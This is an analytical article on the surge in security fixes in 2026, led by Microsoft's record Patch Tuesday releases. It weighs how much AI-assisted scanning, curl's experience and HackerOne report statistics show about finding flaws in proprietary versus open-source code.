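Microsoft releases most of its security updates on one Tuesday each month. On 13 October it fixed 1,413 vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). Muncaster (2026), in *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs*, called it the company's largest round of security updates ever. Microsoft fixed more vulnerabilities that day than in all of 2020, the previous record year, when it fixed 1,261 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*).

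The next release was nearly as large. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, put Microsoft's total for the year at more than 5,100 by 10 November. The table compares Microsoft's releases with the spring figures for other vendors from Stenberg's Netnod slides.

| Vendor or product | Period in 2026 | Vulnerabilities fixed | Earlier level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Spring | 167 | About 100 a month in 2025 |
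| Microsoft | September | Nearly 1,000 | |
| Microsoft | October | 1,413 | |
| Microsoft | November | 1,093 | |
| Apple | Spring | At least 52 | 20 |
| Google Chrome | Spring | 127 | 30 |
| Oracle | Spring | At least 450 | Not given |

Microsoft credits AI, particularly language models, for the number of flaws found. Its figures are therefore strong evidence that proprietary code contained thousands of undiscovered flaws and that AI could help find them. Krebs doesn't say how many of the flaws came from Microsoft's own staff and how many from outside reports.

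The timing suggests that most of the increase came from inside Microsoft. The three autumn releases account for about 3,500 of the 5,100 fixes, which leaves about 1,600 for the first eight months, or some 200 a month. Microsoft then fixed nearly five times that monthly average in September alone. Outside reports to all HackerOne customers rose by 22% from the second quarter to the third, according to Lee, and Microsoft's outside reports would have had to grow far faster to explain the jump. A company that starts running AI tools on all its source code could easily produce such a jump within a few months. Harper (2026), in *Microsoft's October Patch Tuesday Squashes 1,413 Bugs As AI Supercharges Security Hardening*, also treated the October fixes as pre-emptive work.

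Microsoft knew of attacks on only one of the flaws it fixed in October and one of those it fixed in November. This fits the same explanation, since attackers are less likely to know about a flaw that the vendor found first. However, attacks can also go unnoticed.

The other vendors' figures are harder to interpret because the slides don't show who found the flaws or whether AI helped. Chrome is also a poor example of closed code, because Google builds it largely from the open-source project Chromium. Oracle's total covers many products, and without an earlier figure it isn't clear that 450 is an increase.

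### What a patch count leaves out

The October total depends on which products it includes. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft just broke its October Patch Tuesday record again*, counted 1,102 fixes in Windows, which leaves about 300 for Microsoft's other software.

How a vendor defines a vulnerability makes an even bigger difference. In November, curl received 45 findings that Anthropic's scanner had classified as vulnerabilities, and curl's maintainers accepted five of them as vulnerabilities. A vendor that published a CVE for every finding would report nine times as many from the same list. Outsiders can check curl's decisions because the reports and the code are public, but they can't do this for most of Microsoft's 1,413.

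Vendors can also fix flaws they find themselves without announcing them. Some of Microsoft's increase could therefore come from publishing more of its internal findings, though only an enormous change in policy would explain a tenfold rise, and Microsoft attributes the rise to AI. A low count is just as ambiguous. Apple fixed at least nine vulnerabilities in an extra release on 9 November, the day before Microsoft fixed 1,093, but these counts don't show that Apple's code has a hundredth as many flaws.

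CVE counts by vendor can also understate how many flaws are present in proprietary products, because some of those flaws are in open-source components. A flaw in curl, for example, normally gets one CVE, no matter how many closed products contain the affected code.

Most of Microsoft's flaws were not critical, but many were still serious. Microsoft rated at least 78 of the October flaws and 63 of the November ones critical, between 5 and 6% in both months, meaning that attackers could exploit them with little or no help from the user. Nearly half of the November flaws let an attacker who already had some access to a computer gain more. Such a flaw may look minor on its own, but an attacker may need it for the second step of a break-in.

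Security experts told Krebs that such large updates also put extra strain on the security teams of Microsoft's customers. Anyone can compare a program before and after an update to work out what the vendor changed, so a fix can help attackers find the flaw in computers that haven't been updated. Microsoft has paid engineers, so its bottleneck may be the thousands of customers who have to install the updates, rather than a small team reading reports, as it was at curl in 2026.

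### Searching without the source code

The AI results at curl came from people who could read the source code. At least one similar result involves a commercial vendor. Joshua Rogers, who sent curl the long lists of suspected bugs in 2025, also found a critical vulnerability in source code from the browser company Opera Software, where he used to work. The vulnerability was fixed in early September 2025, according to Elektroniktidningen.

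In the Opera case, Rogers found a critical flaw in the code of a commercial vendor where he no longer worked. Elektroniktidningen mentions the flaw alongside his work with AI tools but doesn't say how he found it, how he obtained the code or whether the code was private. If he had access that an ordinary outsider lacks, the case resembles a vendor's internal scan more than an outside report.

Most outsiders have only the compiled program. A compiler turns source code into instructions for the processor, and usually drops the comments and many of the names that programmers gave to functions and data. Specialists can reconstruct much of a program's logic from these instructions, but this reverse engineering takes a lot of work.

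AI tools lose some of their advantages on compiled code. They can't spot a comment that contradicts the code, because a compiled program has no comments. Their knowledge of network protocols and other libraries, which Stenberg also praised, remains useful because a compiled program has to follow the same protocols. An AI agent can also run the program, feed it unusual input and see whether it crashes. The search should therefore be slower and more expensive without the source code, but still possible.

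How much slower is an open question. The curl scans and the Opera finding can't be used to measure the difference, because both used source code. The two Microsoft flaws that attackers were already exploiting, one in the Windows Shell and one in Outlook, show that people outside the company can find flaws in its products, though they may have done so without AI.

AI tools may also do better on open-source code because their models were trained on it. In November Stenberg wrote that AI models had trained on curl's code for years, and that its extensive documentation and thousands of test cases helped explain how AI agents had rewritten curl in another language within weeks. Companies' private code is less likely to be in the training data. Microsoft's results suggest that this isn't a serious obstacle for a vendor, which can give a tool the source code and internal documentation that an outsider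 with only the compiled program lacks.

### Reports from outside

HackerOne's figures are the best available evidence on how many reports companies receive from outsiders. Its customers received 2.3 times as many reports in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and Lee wrote that October was only slightly below the September peak. Growth at curl was broadly similar. By mid-November, it had probably received nearly three times as many reports as in all of 2025.

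HackerOne's customers include many companies with proprietary products, but also open-source projects such as curl and Node.js, and Lee doesn't give separate figures for the two groups. He says the increase affected public programmes, which accept reports from anyone, more than private ones, which limit who can take part. Programmes that covered open-source code received even more reports. Lee attributes this partly to several people running AI scanners on the same code, which also produced more duplicates.

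This is the most useful comparison for outside reports because the platform and period are the same. It suggests that keeping source code private reduces the number of reports but doesn't prevent a rise. The size of the reduction is unclear without figures for each group. Google's decision to pause reports in October fits this pattern, since it applied to the company's reward programme for open-source software.

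Many companies also invite reports about websites and online services. Outside researchers and AI agents can test these by sending requests and studying the replies, without the source code or a copy of the program. Companies whose products run online may therefore receive many AI-assisted reports even if nobody outside has seen their code.

The same number of reports can cause much less strain at a company than at an open-source project. HackerOne used more staff and its AI agents to process about 2.4 times as many reports in October as a year earlier, roughly matching the growth in submissions. Companies can also narrow what they accept or make a programme private. curl uses HackerOne too, but its own small team still has to judge every report.

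In October, HackerOne validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours, according to Lee. This figure doesn't refute Shubham Shah's complaint about slow reviews, because it covers only critical reports and excludes the time companies took to fix the flaws.

Stenberg's slide is therefore good advice for open-source projects. If curl closed its source code, attackers could still scan the versions it has already published for any undiscovered flaws. The project might get fewer reports, but it would have fewer people able to find and fix mistakes, and it would probably lose access to Anthropic's scanner, a service for open-source projects.
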